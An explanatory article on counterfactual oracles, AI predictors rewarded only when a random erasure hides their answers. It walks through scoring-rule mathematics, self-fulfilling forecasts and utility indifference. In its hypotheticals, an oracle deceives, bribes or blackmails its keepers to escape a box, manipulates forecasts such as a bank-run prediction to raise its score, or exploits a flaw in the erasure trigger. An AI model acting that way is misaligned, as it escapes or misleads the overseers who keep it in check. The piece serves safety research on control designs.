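# Counterfactual oracles: AI predictors rewarded only when their answers go unread

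## Oracles, episodes and predictions that change what they predict

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. In 2017, the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed a version called a counterfactual oracle. It earns a reward for accuracy only in rare, randomly chosen cases in which its answer stays hidden from people, so it gains nothing by writing an answer meant to sway its readers. It is called counterfactual because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

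The proposal responds to the fact that people act on a useful oracle's answers, which changes the world. An oracle rewarded according to how the world turns out can therefore influence its own rewards through its answers. Some forecasts also come true only because somebody read them.

### Why confinement is not enough

The idea of an oracle grew out of the worry that people may one day build AI systems far more capable than themselves, with goals that do not match their own. Getting the goals right has proved hard, so one might at least restrict what the system can do. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined this approach under the name Oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box*. They analysed and criticised various methods of controlling such a system and found considerable challenges even in so narrow a design.

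The obvious method is confinement, or "boxing", in which engineers cut the machine off from everything except a single channel that carries its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suppose that the engineers do this perfectly, but point out that somebody still reads the answers. A sufficiently knowledgeable system could use them to befriend, deceive, bribe or blackmail its keepers. Less noticeably, it could give answers whose effects in the world eventually lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle players talked their way out surprisingly often. These games are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that conversation alone can be enough for an oracle to escape.

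Nobody knows how persuasive a future system might be, or how careful its users will be. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by assuming the worst and reducing the situation to a small decision problem. The oracle starts in a state where someone has just asked it a question, and it chooses one output from o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. Outputs o₁ to oₙ are ordinary answers that end the process. Output e is an answer that eventually lets the oracle escape its box and receive the maximum reward, which is strictly higher than the reward for any other outcome. A system that maximises reward therefore picks e.

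The model assumes that some sequence of words would lead to the oracle's release, that the oracle can find it, and that release would increase its reward. The conclusion follows directly from these assumptions. Any of them could be false of a real system, so the model is not evidence that a real oracle would try to escape. It is useful as a test of designs. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that a design that stays safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle with an escape output available will also be safe in easier cases. A designer can pass the test by removing e from the list of possible outputs or by ensuring that e earns no reward.

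### Episodes, rewards and proper scoring rules

A designer might make escape worthless to the oracle and still get good answers by controlling what reward it receives and when. An episode consists of one question, one answer and at most one reward, and nothing that happens afterwards is meant to matter to the oracle. The reward is a number that a program computes once the truth is known.

Suppose an oracle is asked to predict a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year in millions, and answers with a number o. The oracle's expectation of F, written 𝔼(F), is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. The designer wants the oracle to report o = 𝔼(F). A scoring rule S(F, o) is *proper* if its expected value is highest when the oracle does so.

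Some sensible-looking rules do not qualify. Suppose a profit will be 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so its expectation is 7. If the designer penalises the oracle by the absolute difference between F and o, the average penalty is 4.2 for reporting 7 and 3 for reporting 10. The oracle will therefore report 10, which is the median, and the designer will learn nothing about the 0.3 probability of making no profit.

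Squaring the distance repairs this. Let S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Write F − o as the sum of F − 𝔼(F) and 𝔼(F) − o, square it, and take the expectation. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

𝔼[S(F, o)] = −Var(F) − (𝔼(F) − o)².

The variance Var(F) measures how unpredictable F is and does not depend on the oracle's answer. The other term is never positive and is zero only at o = 𝔼(F), so the oracle does best by reporting its true expectation. In the example, an answer of 7 scores −21 on average, an answer of 5 scores −25 and an answer of 10 scores −30.

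Squared error is one member of a large family. For any strictly convex differentiable function g, that is, any smooth curve that bends upwards throughout, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the proper scoring rule

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

This works because the expected score of an answer o is the height at 𝔼(F) of the tangent line to the curve g at o. A curve that bends upwards lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch, so the highest tangent line at 𝔼(F) is the one that touches the curve there. The expected score is therefore highest when o = 𝔼(F). With g(o) = o², the score is 2oF − o², which is the negative squared error plus F². Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the oracle has no influence over F², which makes the two rules interchangeable.

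We could ignore Var(F) in the derivation above because the answer could not affect it. Once people read the answer and respond to it, their response can change Var(F).

### Forecasts that people read

Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out what happens then. They describe the readers' response with a function f, where f(p) is the probability of the event after people have read the forecast p and reacted to it. The forecaster knows f, but the person asking does not. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is accurate after everyone has seen it. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it comes true, or nearer to true, because people read it. The two properties often occur together, but a forecast can be a fixed point without being self-fulfilling. For example, a published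 forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fixed point, but reading it has no effect on whether the sun rises.

If f is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast produce small changes in the outcome, it has at least one fixed point. For a single probability, a graph shows why, because an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere. If readers respond so that any shift in the forecast produces a smaller shift in the outcome, there is exactly one fixed point. If some shifts in the forecast produce larger shifts in the outcome, there may be several.

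A bank run is the standard case of amplification. Depositors who expect a run withdraw their money, and their withdrawals are the run. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, and take the probability after publication to be

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. For each of five forecasts, the table gives the real chance of a run, calculated from this formula, and the expected squared error, where F is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. A lower error means a higher reward.

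| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Compare the forecast of 10% with the forecast of 90%. Somebody who checked the newspaper's record over many such banks would find that, where it printed 10%, one bank in ten had a run, and where it printed 90%, nine in ten did. Both records are perfectly calibrated and both earn the same average score. One set of depositors mostly still has a bank. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer that outcome to the other, because it compares the forecast with the world that followed and never with the world that a different forecast would have produced. (The 60% point is also accurate, though it is precarious. Any forecast slightly above or below it leads to a real chance a little farther away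 from it still.)

The last row shows a worse problem. An oracle that maximises its expected score and knows how readers respond will announce that a run is certain, rather than publish either of the calibrated forecasts. The announcement is false, since the real chance is 94.6%, but it makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the score by more than the exaggeration lowers it. In the formula for squared error, the oracle has reduced Var(F), the term it was not supposed to be able to affect.

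A designer who picks a proper scoring rule for convenience can also unintentionally give the oracle a stake in whether the bank fails. Squared error gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected score. The supposedly equivalent rule 2oF − o² has an expected value of o² at any fixed point, which is 0.01 for calm and 0.81 for collapse, so it rewards the oracle more for collapse. If the oracle is instead asked for the probability that there will be *no* run, the same formula rewards it more for calm.

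Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in the bank example can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule (one where the honest report is the only best report). For each rule, they construct a case in which readers damp the forecast and a single fixed point exists, but the best-scoring forecast lies elsewhere. When they draw the response function at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of 0% or 100%. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes under 1,000 randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast missed the real probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as straight-line distance across the five numbers. The simulations show that misreporting is common in the mathematics and often not small, but random linear responses cannot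 establish how far real forecasts move real outcomes.

A better scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer who knows an upper limit on how strongly readers respond can choose a rule that keeps the best forecast as close to the truth as desired. They also prove that every such rule rewards accuracy very unevenly across probabilities. They compare one to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With several fixed points, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest of them. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives the guarantee at all.

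### Steering without intent

Armstrong argued in 2019 that a forecaster can change the world a great deal just by being accurate, without calculating how to do so. His post *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad* opens with a rich donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and, before handing it over, asks the charity to predict the gift. Whatever amount the charity predicts, the donor tears up the cheque and writes a new one for a pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is then zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead adds a pound, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is the limit. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either result, and whether the donor adds or subtracts a pound determines whether the charity gets £2,000,000 or nothing.

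Armstrong concedes that real donors do not behave like this. Self-fulfilling forecasts, notably in politics, tend to arise where the outcome was already close and the forecast gives it a small nudge. He is more worried about forecasts that put a new course of action into the reader's head. In one example, the owner of a company that makes a hundred thousand a year asks an AI for next year's profit, and the answer is zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen some disaster and closes the firm, so the profit is zero. Had the answer been ten million, the owner might have searched the company's projects for the one wild gamble that could earn that much, and put all the money into it. Armstrong's most extreme example is a forecast of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits, split up and turned into letters, spell SUPERINT. The reader takes the hint and builds a superintelligence, which produces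 the profit. On Armstrong's account, the forecaster only needs to find a number that comes true when published, and need not be malicious or want a superintelligence.

These are stories, and one commenter under the post objected that a simple predictor could never produce such a number, because the past data it learns from contains no self-fulfilling forecasts of this exotic kind. Armstrong grants that a predictor that has only ever given standard stock-market forecasts is unlikely to suddenly produce a manipulative one. He expects the change to be gradual. Even routine forecasts alter behaviour a little, so a predictor that keeps learning will come to favour the routine forecasts that confirm themselves best, and in doing so will learn how people respond. The disagreement depends on whether the predictor keeps learning from outcomes that its own forecasts have influenced. If it does not,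 the objection looks strong to me.

In October of the same year, Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a forecasting machine whose name later writers on the problem borrowed. The discussion of the story includes an everyday example of the feedback. Someone often asks the machine what he will do next, and often does what it predicts when he can see how. At first the machine predicts him as it would anyone. Because he tends to follow the forecasts, his behaviour becomes a little more regular. The machine then learns the regular patterns, especially the forecasts that work best as suggestions, and his behaviour becomes more regular again, though the machine does not aim to make him predictable.

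Building a predictor with no concept of itself might not fully prevent this. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) described a predictor that models most of the world coarsely and adds detail only where it improves the forecast, so it may never model its own workings closely. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he noted that even a coarse model can include the observation that forecasts from a certain source always seem to come true. A predictor that has learned this pattern about its own forecasts may make self-fulfilling ones without understanding that it makes them.

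### Manipulation and drift

Manipulation and drift are different dangers and call for different precautions. *Manipulation* occurs when a reward-maximiser works out how readers will respond to each possible answer and deliberately picks the one whose consequences bring it the most reward. The oracle that picks e is manipulating, and so is the one that announces that a bank run is certain. *Drift* is the movement of a predictor towards some fixed point because training keeps correcting it against outcomes that its own forecasts helped to cause. It can happen without any reasoning about how readers will respond.

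The bank example shows how drift works. Suppose the newspaper's AI starts at 50%, and after each round its developers correct the forecast to the real chance that followed. The forecasts run 50%, 48%, 45%, 41%, and keep falling until they settle at 10%. If the AI starts at 70%, they run 70%, 72%, 74%, and keep rising until they settle at 90%. Forecasts that start below 60% fall, and those that start above it rise. The starting point alone decides whether the bank's customers end up in the calm world or the panicked one, and no step in the procedure compares the two worlds or favours either.

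Ordinary machine-learning training behaves in much the same way. Developers usually adjust a model by gradient descent, which changes its parameters a little at a time in the direction that would have improved the last score. To find that direction, the training program takes the outcome as given and calculates only how a different forecast would have scored against it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, 2023) analyses training of this kind. A stop-gradient makes the training program treat some quantity as a constant, in this case the readers' response. Under suitable conditions the forecasts converge to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues regard that as possibly safer than score-maximising, since the forecasts are honest and nothing selects among fixed points for a purpose.

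This safety depends on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that some common reinforcement learning techniques, in which a system tries out answers and learns which ones score highest, do take the readers' response into account and lead back to the score-maximising forecast. Developers can also bring it back by accident if they try many training set-ups and keep the one with the highest accumulated score, because this favours set-ups whose forecasts shape their own outcomes. Even a model trained by plain gradient descent may end up pursuing a different objective on new questions. Developers who rely on the training method to rule out manipulation therefore need to know how the model was selected as well as how it was trained.

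Manipulation and drift both require the outcome that sets the score to depend on somebody having read the answer. If nobody reads the newspaper's forecast, the chance of a run is the same whatever the AI answers, so the function f is flat. That chance is then the only fixed point, and a reward-maximiser and a drifting learner both arrive at it.

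## Writing the reward so that only unread answers count

A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for hidden answers, but people need to see most of its answers for it to be useful. A random erasure event, E, therefore hides only a small share of them, say one in a hundred. When E occurs, a program withholds the answer, waits for the true value to emerge and computes the score. The oracle doesn't know whether E will occur when it writes an answer, so it writes every answer as though nobody will see it.

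### The formula

As before, F is the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule. The indicator I_E equals 1 if E occurs and 0 if it does not. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke set the reward to

R = I_E · S(F, o).

To find the answer that maximises this, take the expected reward for an arbitrary answer o. Episodes in which people read the answer contribute zero, which leaves

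𝔼[R | o] = P(E | o) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E, o].

The answer might raise this number dishonestly by changing the chance of erasure or by changing F. The design blocks both routes. The designer ties E to a random process that the oracle cannot influence, so P(E | o) is the same number ε for every answer. And when E occurs nobody reads the answer, so F has the same distribution whatever the oracle wrote. The expected reward is therefore

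𝔼[R | o] = ε · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

The oracle is now predicting a quantity it cannot influence, which is the situation proper scoring rules suit. Its best answer is o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. With squared error, the expected reward is −ε[Var(F | E) + (𝔼(F | E) − o)²]. The newspaper's AI that announced that a bank run was certain raised its score by shrinking the variance. This oracle cannot change the variance, because no depositor sees its forecast in the episodes that count toward its reward.

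The erasure probability ε only scales the expected reward, so all possible answers rank in the same order whether ε is one in a hundred or one in a million. However, a system that learns from its rewards would have far fewer to learn from at one in a million. The reward for read answers can be any constant c, not just zero, as long as it is the same for every answer.

An answer that would persuade its reader to release the oracle earns nothing extra, because it works only if someone reads it. Armstrong announced the design in a post called *Oracle paper*, and one reader of the post doubted this claim. The reader suggested that the oracle could give a manipulative answer to every question until somebody saw one, freed the oracle and gave it the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer and continues until the truth is known only if the answer stays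 hidden, so the oracle gains nothing from its release. The reader objected that this assumes a cooperative AI. Armstrong answered that the designers write the reward, so they can in theory define it episode by episode and train the oracle in the same way. The derivation above depends on that reply. It describes a system that maximises R and gives no assurance about a system that has come to pursue a different goal.

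### A forecast that could make itself true

Suppose an oracle is asked how likely a town's petrol stations are to run dry this week. If nobody reads its forecast, the chance is 30%. If it announces 80%, worried drivers fill their tanks and the chance rises to 80%. If it announces 30%, drivers don't worry and the chance stays at 30%. The oracle's score is 1 − (F − o)², where o is the probability it forecasts and F is 1 if the stations run dry and 0 if they do not.

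Both announcements are accurate once people have read them. An accurate forecast p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.84 for 80% and 0.79 for 30%. An oracle rewarded for its score on published forecasts will therefore announce 80%, which raises its score by 0.05 and the chance of a shortage by fifty percentage points.

Suppose a counterfactual oracle faces the same choice, with an erasure chance of 1%. If E occurs, the stations run dry with probability 30% whichever answer the oracle wrote. An answer of 80% then has a squared error of 0.04 with probability 0.3 and 0.64 with probability 0.7, so the average error is 0.46 and the expected score is 0.54. An answer of 30% still has an expected score of 0.79. The last column shows these scores multiplied by the 1% chance that the score counts.

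| Answer | Chance of a shortage if people read it | Expected score, ordinary oracle | Chance of a shortage if nobody reads it | Expected reward, counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.84 | 30% | 0.0054 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.79 | 30% | 0.0079 |

The counterfactual oracle forecasts 30%. The town reads that forecast in 99 episodes out of 100, and it is right in those episodes only because the example assumes that announcing 30% changes nothing. If the announcement had reassured drivers and lowered the chance to 20%, the oracle would still have forecast 30%, because it predicts what would happen in a week when nobody reads its forecast.

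### Several questions, and the likeliest value

The same reward works for several quantities at once. The oracle gives an answer o₁, …, o_k to each of F₁, …, F_k, and the designer adds up the scores:

R = I_E · [S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_k, o_k)].

When E occurs, nobody reads any of the answers, so none of them can affect the quantities being forecast, and the oracle does best by reporting its expectation of each one. This requires a single erasure event for all the answers. If the designer instead drew a separate random event for each answer, people would sometimes read the forecast of the petrol shortage while the forecast of the queues stayed hidden and earned a reward. The oracle could then say that a shortage was certain, to make the queues long and predictable.

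An expectation can also be a poor summary. The firm with a 0.7 chance of a profit of 10 and a 0.3 chance of none will never report its expected profit of 7. The designer could ask instead for the most likely value v and its probability p. Let H be 1 if F turns out to equal v and 0 otherwise, and set

R = I_E · (2pH − p²).

Whatever value v the oracle names, it maximizes its expected score under this rule by reporting q, the true probability of v in an erased episode. The expected score is then q², so the oracle names the most likely value. For the firm, the answer "10, with probability 0.7" has an expected score of 0.49, and "0, with probability 0.3" has 0.09.

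Squared error was interchangeable with this rule when the designer had fixed the question, but it fails when the oracle picks the value. Under −(H − p)², an honest probability has an expected score of −q(1 − q), which is zero for a value that cannot occur. The oracle could name a profit of 400, give it probability zero and receive a perfect score for a useless answer. The two rules differ by H², which the oracle can now influence even when nobody reads its answer, because H depends on the value it picks. A designer who wants the whole distribution can avoid this problem by asking one yes-or-no question for each possible value and adding up the scores.

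### From indifference to erased answers

The idea of controlling an agent by making part of its reward constant grew out of work on shutting down AI systems. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest sign of defection. This threat does little to restrain a very capable AI, which would first take control of the explosives or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up as much as continuing to operate, it would have no reason to interfere with the detonator, and its easiest plan for defecting would leave the detonator working.

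Armstrong's method changes the AI's utility function u, the function that assigns a value to every possible world. Let X be a random event that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and does nothing if it comes out as 0. Group together the worlds that share the same history up to X, and let U₁ and U₀ be the average utility of those in which X is 1 and those in which X is 0. The new utility v equals u where X is 0, and

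v = u − U₁ + U₀

where X is 1. If the AI values destruction at 0 on average and survival at 10, the correction adds 10 to every world in which the explosives go off. The AI then expects 10 in either case, and a change in the chance of an explosion from 1% to 99% makes no difference to it. The designer does not need to understand u to make this change.

The correction is hard to apply. Armstrong thought people probably couldn't sort possible worlds into the required groups, which would leave the job to the AI, and he called that potentially dangerous. He also recommended using a quantum measurement for X, so that the probability stays constant and the AI never has to average over worlds it has already ruled out.

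The counterfactual oracle's reward omits the balancing term and is zero when people read the answer. This makes it much easier to compute but gives up some protection. The 2010 agent would gain nothing by changing the chance of X, even if it could, whereas the oracle in the petrol example would double its expected reward, from 0.0079 to 0.0158, if it could raise the chance of erasure from 1% to 2%. If the score were −(F − o)², an honest answer would have a small expected loss in erased episodes, and the oracle would gain by making erasure rarer. Both scores lead to an answer of 30% as long as the oracle cannot influence E.

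Other people came up with random discarding without starting from detonators. In 2012, readers of the online forum LessWrong were debating the safety of predictors, which the reference page *Oracle AI* describes as systems that turn a body of data into a probability distribution over future data. One commenter suggested giving the predictor a quantum random number generator, so that with some small probability it would print only a message telling its users to run it again tomorrow. All its forecasts would describe what happens if it prints that message. The commenter was unsure whether the idea was new or how safe it was. A reply pointed out that the users would run it again the next day and presumably get much the same forecast, so the forecast would still affect events, only a day later. In a harsher variant, the predictor would occasionally delete its own source code, with no backups,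 and its users would have to build a new one with a different algorithm.

These suggestions specify what the predictor should assume, so they need a system that can condition its forecasts on one of its own outputs. A sceptical commenter asked how a predictor would recognise itself inside its own simulation of the world. The reward R doesn't require this ability. In an erased episode, the oracle writes a real answer and a program scores it. The conditioning on E follows because no other episode gives any reward.

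Another reply in the 2012 discussion mentioned utility indifference as a way round the problem. Armstrong later developed indifference into a device he called a false thermodynamic miracle. A signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas. It almost always arrives intact, but there is a tiny chance that the random motion of the molecules replaces it with a random signal. If an AI's utility is constant in every world where the signal is not replaced, its actions can affect its utility only in worlds where the signal is replaced, so it acts as if the replacement were certain.

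Armstrong's example was a 100-digit binary code that switches on another AI. The engineers send the code, and the indifferent AI fully expects it to arrive, but plans as if it had one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting through. When the code does arrive, the AI can still act sensibly, because the worlds it cares about include one in which noise happened to produce exactly that code. That miracle is false because, as everyone else knows, the original signal got through.

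Armstrong's *An Oracle standard trick* proposed passing every oracle's output through a process of this kind by default, so that the oracle acts as if nobody will ever read its message. The post presents this as an extra precaution on top of whatever else makes the oracle answer well. Another post, about a machine that predicts tennis matches, came closer to the later design. It put the output through a randomised scrubber with a tiny chance of erasing it, and had the machine maximise its expected accuracy given that the output was erased.

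*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* made the erased episode the only source of reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) presented the general theory separately in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, where they sorted the techniques by what they achieve. Some make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event. Others, the closest descendants of the 2010 correction, move an agent smoothly from one reward to another. The counterfactual oracle uses a technique they call *effective disbelief*, in which an agent behaves as if some event could never happen. In reply to a question from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the counterfactual design did not need a reward function, and that a system that learns to continue sequences could have the same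 property.

### Acting on a disbelief without holding it

Armstrong and O'Rourke introduce effective disbelief with a coin. Someone certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who knows the coin is fair, but whose reward is fixed in advance if it lands heads, will make the same bets, because losing the bet would not reduce that reward.

The general statement concerns any event Z whose probability is the same whatever the agent does, which they call an *unriggable* event. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. An agent that has ruled Z out and maximises a reward R values the policy at

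V(π) = 𝔼[R | not Z, π].

Now take an agent that has accurate beliefs and receives a constant c whenever Z happens and R whenever it does not. It values the same policy at

c · P(Z) + P(not Z) · V(π).

P(Z) does not depend on π, so this is V(π) multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The two agents therefore rank all policies in the same order and behave identically. The counterfactual oracle is the case where Z is the event that people read the answer, R is the score S(F, o), and c is zero. So the oracle that maximises I_E · S(F, o) behaves like an accuracy-maximising oracle that is certain nobody will read its answers.

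Armstrong and O'Rourke's main worked example uses a very similar arrangement with a robot instead of an oracle. The robot gives wristbands to concertgoers it judges old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks 1% of attendees, corrects any mistakes and penalises the robot for them. The robot also earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it does best by giving wristbands to everybody. Its expected reward is then 0.99 per attendee, against about 0.5 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. They then make the reward zero whenever the human does not check, so the robot acts as if the human will check every attendee. Giving a teenager a wristband would then lead to a penalty and no sale, so the robot gives wristbands only to people it thinks are adults.

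The oracle acts as if nobody will read its answer, but it doesn't have to believe this. It can know that people will read its answer 99 times in 100, and exactly why its designers wrote the reward as they did. One commenter on *An Oracle standard trick* objected that a clever AI would notice what its makers had done, but noticing would change nothing because they haven't deceived it. Another commenter asked why an AI that thinks nobody is listening would send messages at all. It would send them because the counterfactual reward only rewards messages that nobody reads.

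The oracle's answers can still be false about the actual world. If somebody asks a counterfactual oracle for the probability that people will read its present answer, the best-scoring reply is zero, because 𝔼(F | E) is zero for that question. Even if the oracle has an accurate estimate, its reward gives it no reason to report it. A commenter under the same post worried about a related case. Some oracles earn their reward from a reader's reaction, so the designer cannot make them disregard reading entirely. The post suggests isolating the first reader and making the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb will explode before that person can talk to anyone else. The commenter suspected that an imminent explosion would change the answers to some questions. Armstrong correctly replied that the oracle's beliefs stay accurate, but any forecast about the days after the supposed explosion would still describe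 a world where the bomb went off.

The event that the oracle disbelieves therefore also determines the world that its answers describe. A reader of *Oracle paper* proposed making the oracle disregard all its future answers as well as the present one, so that people could safely ask the same question again. Armstrong pointed out that with n questions the reward would then depend on n erasures, which have probability εⁿ. All the answers would describe a world in which every reply had been erased and the oracle's users were probably behaving very oddly. He preferred to make erasure rarer and forbid people from asking again.

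Some commenters under *An Oracle standard trick* disliked separating what a system believes from how it acts, and expected the separation to be fragile. Armstrong replied that the decision procedure remains ordinary and only the values are unusual. He thought a system that rewrites its own code would be much more likely to keep its values than to keep an odd decision procedure. He had been more cautious in 2010, when he expected an indifferent AI normally to replace its utility function with another indifferent one. He warned then that this was not guaranteed, for instance if another agent threatened to destroy indifferent AIs.

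Making an agent actually believe something false would be a worse option. The post *JFK was not assassinated* imagines an agent that gives zero probability to the assassination of President Kennedy. Before the shooting, it would have sent the bodyguards home. Afterwards, it would dismiss the films and the witnesses as fakes or mistakes. Over the years, it would learn that the supposed conspiracy never slips up, and so would come to expect the same future evidence as everyone else. Eventually it might explain the past evidence as an unrepeatable miracle. The agent would keep its false belief, but the belief would have almost no effect on what it expects to happen next, so the belief could no longer be used to control it.

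For an oracle, the post proposes the reverse, so that assuming nobody reads the answer changes what the oracle expects afterwards but not what it believes about the past. A truly random erasure achieves this because it gives no information about earlier events. If a program hid answers only on days when a storm had closed the office, 𝔼(F | E) would be a forecast for stormy days. The post also notes that once people have read the message, an oracle that treats that reading as impossible is in the same position as the agent that denies the assassination. The post proposes resetting the oracle at that point. A counterfactual oracle has by then finished its episode and has no further answer to give.

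## Building an erasure event the oracle cannot influence

The argument that a counterfactual oracle reports its true expectation assumes that the chance of erasure is the same number ε for every answer. Engineers have to make this precisely true of a real machine, because if the chance depends even slightly on the answer, it can distort the forecasts people read.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable events

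Armstrong and O'Rourke give the formal definition of an unriggable event in their paper on indifference methods. They describe an event X by its indicator I_X, which gives the probability that X happened in each complete history, a history being the record of what an agent has observed and done. For a partial history h and a policy π, let I_X^π(h) be the average of I_X over the ways the history could continue if the agent follows π. The event is unriggable if

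I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′. An oracle acts only once, by answering, so for the erasure event this reduces to P(E | o) = ε for every answer o.

They use "uninfluenceable" for a stronger property, which Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define for agents that learn their goals as they act. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a career. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career. The process is uninfluenceable only if the world has already settled the outcome and asking merely reveals it, as when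 the parents always agree. Applied to erasure, the requirement is

P(E | h) = Σ_μ P(E | μ) · P(μ | h),

where μ ranges over the possible worlds. The oracle's history can change its estimate of which world it is in, but each world fixes the chance of erasure by itself.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the difference in a small simulated grid. The agent could walk to either parent to ask whether to become a banker or a doctor, then collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step cost 0.1. They defined the mother's answer as correct. An ordinary agent learned to ask the father, who was nearer, and could expect 5.2 by its own measure, but it earned only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer. An agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say learned to ask her and earned 5.0.

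An erasure event can have the same flaw. In the earlier petrol station example, the chance of a shortage is 30% if nobody reads the forecast, and the score is 1 − (F − o)². Suppose that an answer can be hidden by a random number generator or by an unforeseen refinery breakdown, which always empties the stations, and that each has a 1% chance of occurring. Suppose also that a software quirk lets the answer's wording determine which trigger applies. The chance of erasure is then 1% whatever the oracle writes, so E is unriggable. But an oracle that selects the breakdown trigger and forecasts a certain shortage gets a perfect score whenever E occurs. Its expected reward is 0.0100, against 0.0079 for an honest forecast under the generator, and people read its false alarm on the other 99 days in 100.

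Keeping only the breakdown trigger would make E uninfluenceable and leave the forecast just as useless. The builder therefore needs an event that no answer can alter and that is also unrelated to the quantity in question. (The vocabulary varies between authors. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is what Armstrong calls unriggable.)

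### From the question to the reward

A computer's ordinary random numbers come from a formula and a starting value called a seed, so an oracle that worked out the seed could predict every draw. If the seed comes from the clock, an oracle that can choose when to answer can also choose the draw. A physical source, such as the quantum measurement that Armstrong recommended for his detonator in 2010, has no seed. Engineers should also fix the time and length of the answer, so that the oracle controls only the content.

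The draw should come after the oracle has committed to an answer, because in a real machine the oracle might find out the result of an earlier draw. If it learned that people were going to read its answer, an honest forecast and an escape message would both earn zero, so it would have a reason to be accurate only when nobody was going to read the answer. In the mathematics the order makes no difference. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof about the wristband robot puts the draw before the robot acts, as a hidden variable that turns on with probability 1/100 and that the robot cannot change.

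Christiano described a version in which the random draw that selects answers for training happens after the oracle has answered. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, quotes his reasoning that if the learner cannot predict the draw, the answers used for training cannot differ noticeably from the rest. Because the answer already exists at the time of the draw, it might affect the random generator. The generator should therefore have no connection to the computer that holds the answer, and should send only a single yes or no to the program that releases or withholds it.

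Until the draw, the answer is stored where nobody can read it. If E does not occur, the machine records a reward of zero and shuts the oracle down, and only then displays the answer.

If E occurs, the answer stays in the store. Wei Dai requires it to stay isolated until the score is computed, so that it cannot affect the true value the judge will compare it with. People may still see the question, which doesn't depend on the answer. The judge cannot be completely sealed off, because it needs data on what happened. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the judge follows F in a source that the designers chose in advance. The engineers can limit the judge to one incoming feed and one number as output. For a forecast of next year's profit, the episode stays open for a year, during which the oracle must output nothing more. If E does not occur, the episode closes at once and the operators can start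 another oracle on new questions.

Finally, the designers must choose ε. The same answer scores best whatever the size of ε, but a smaller ε leaves less margin for other mistakes. Suppose a flaw gives a persuasive answer a probability q of earning a reward of 1 in a read episode. With ε at 1%, the honest petrol forecast has an expected reward of 0.0079, so the persuasive answer has the higher expected reward once q exceeds about 0.8%. With ε at one in a million, that threshold falls to about eight in ten million. A larger ε gives more margin but hides more answers from users.

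### What a change in the odds is worth

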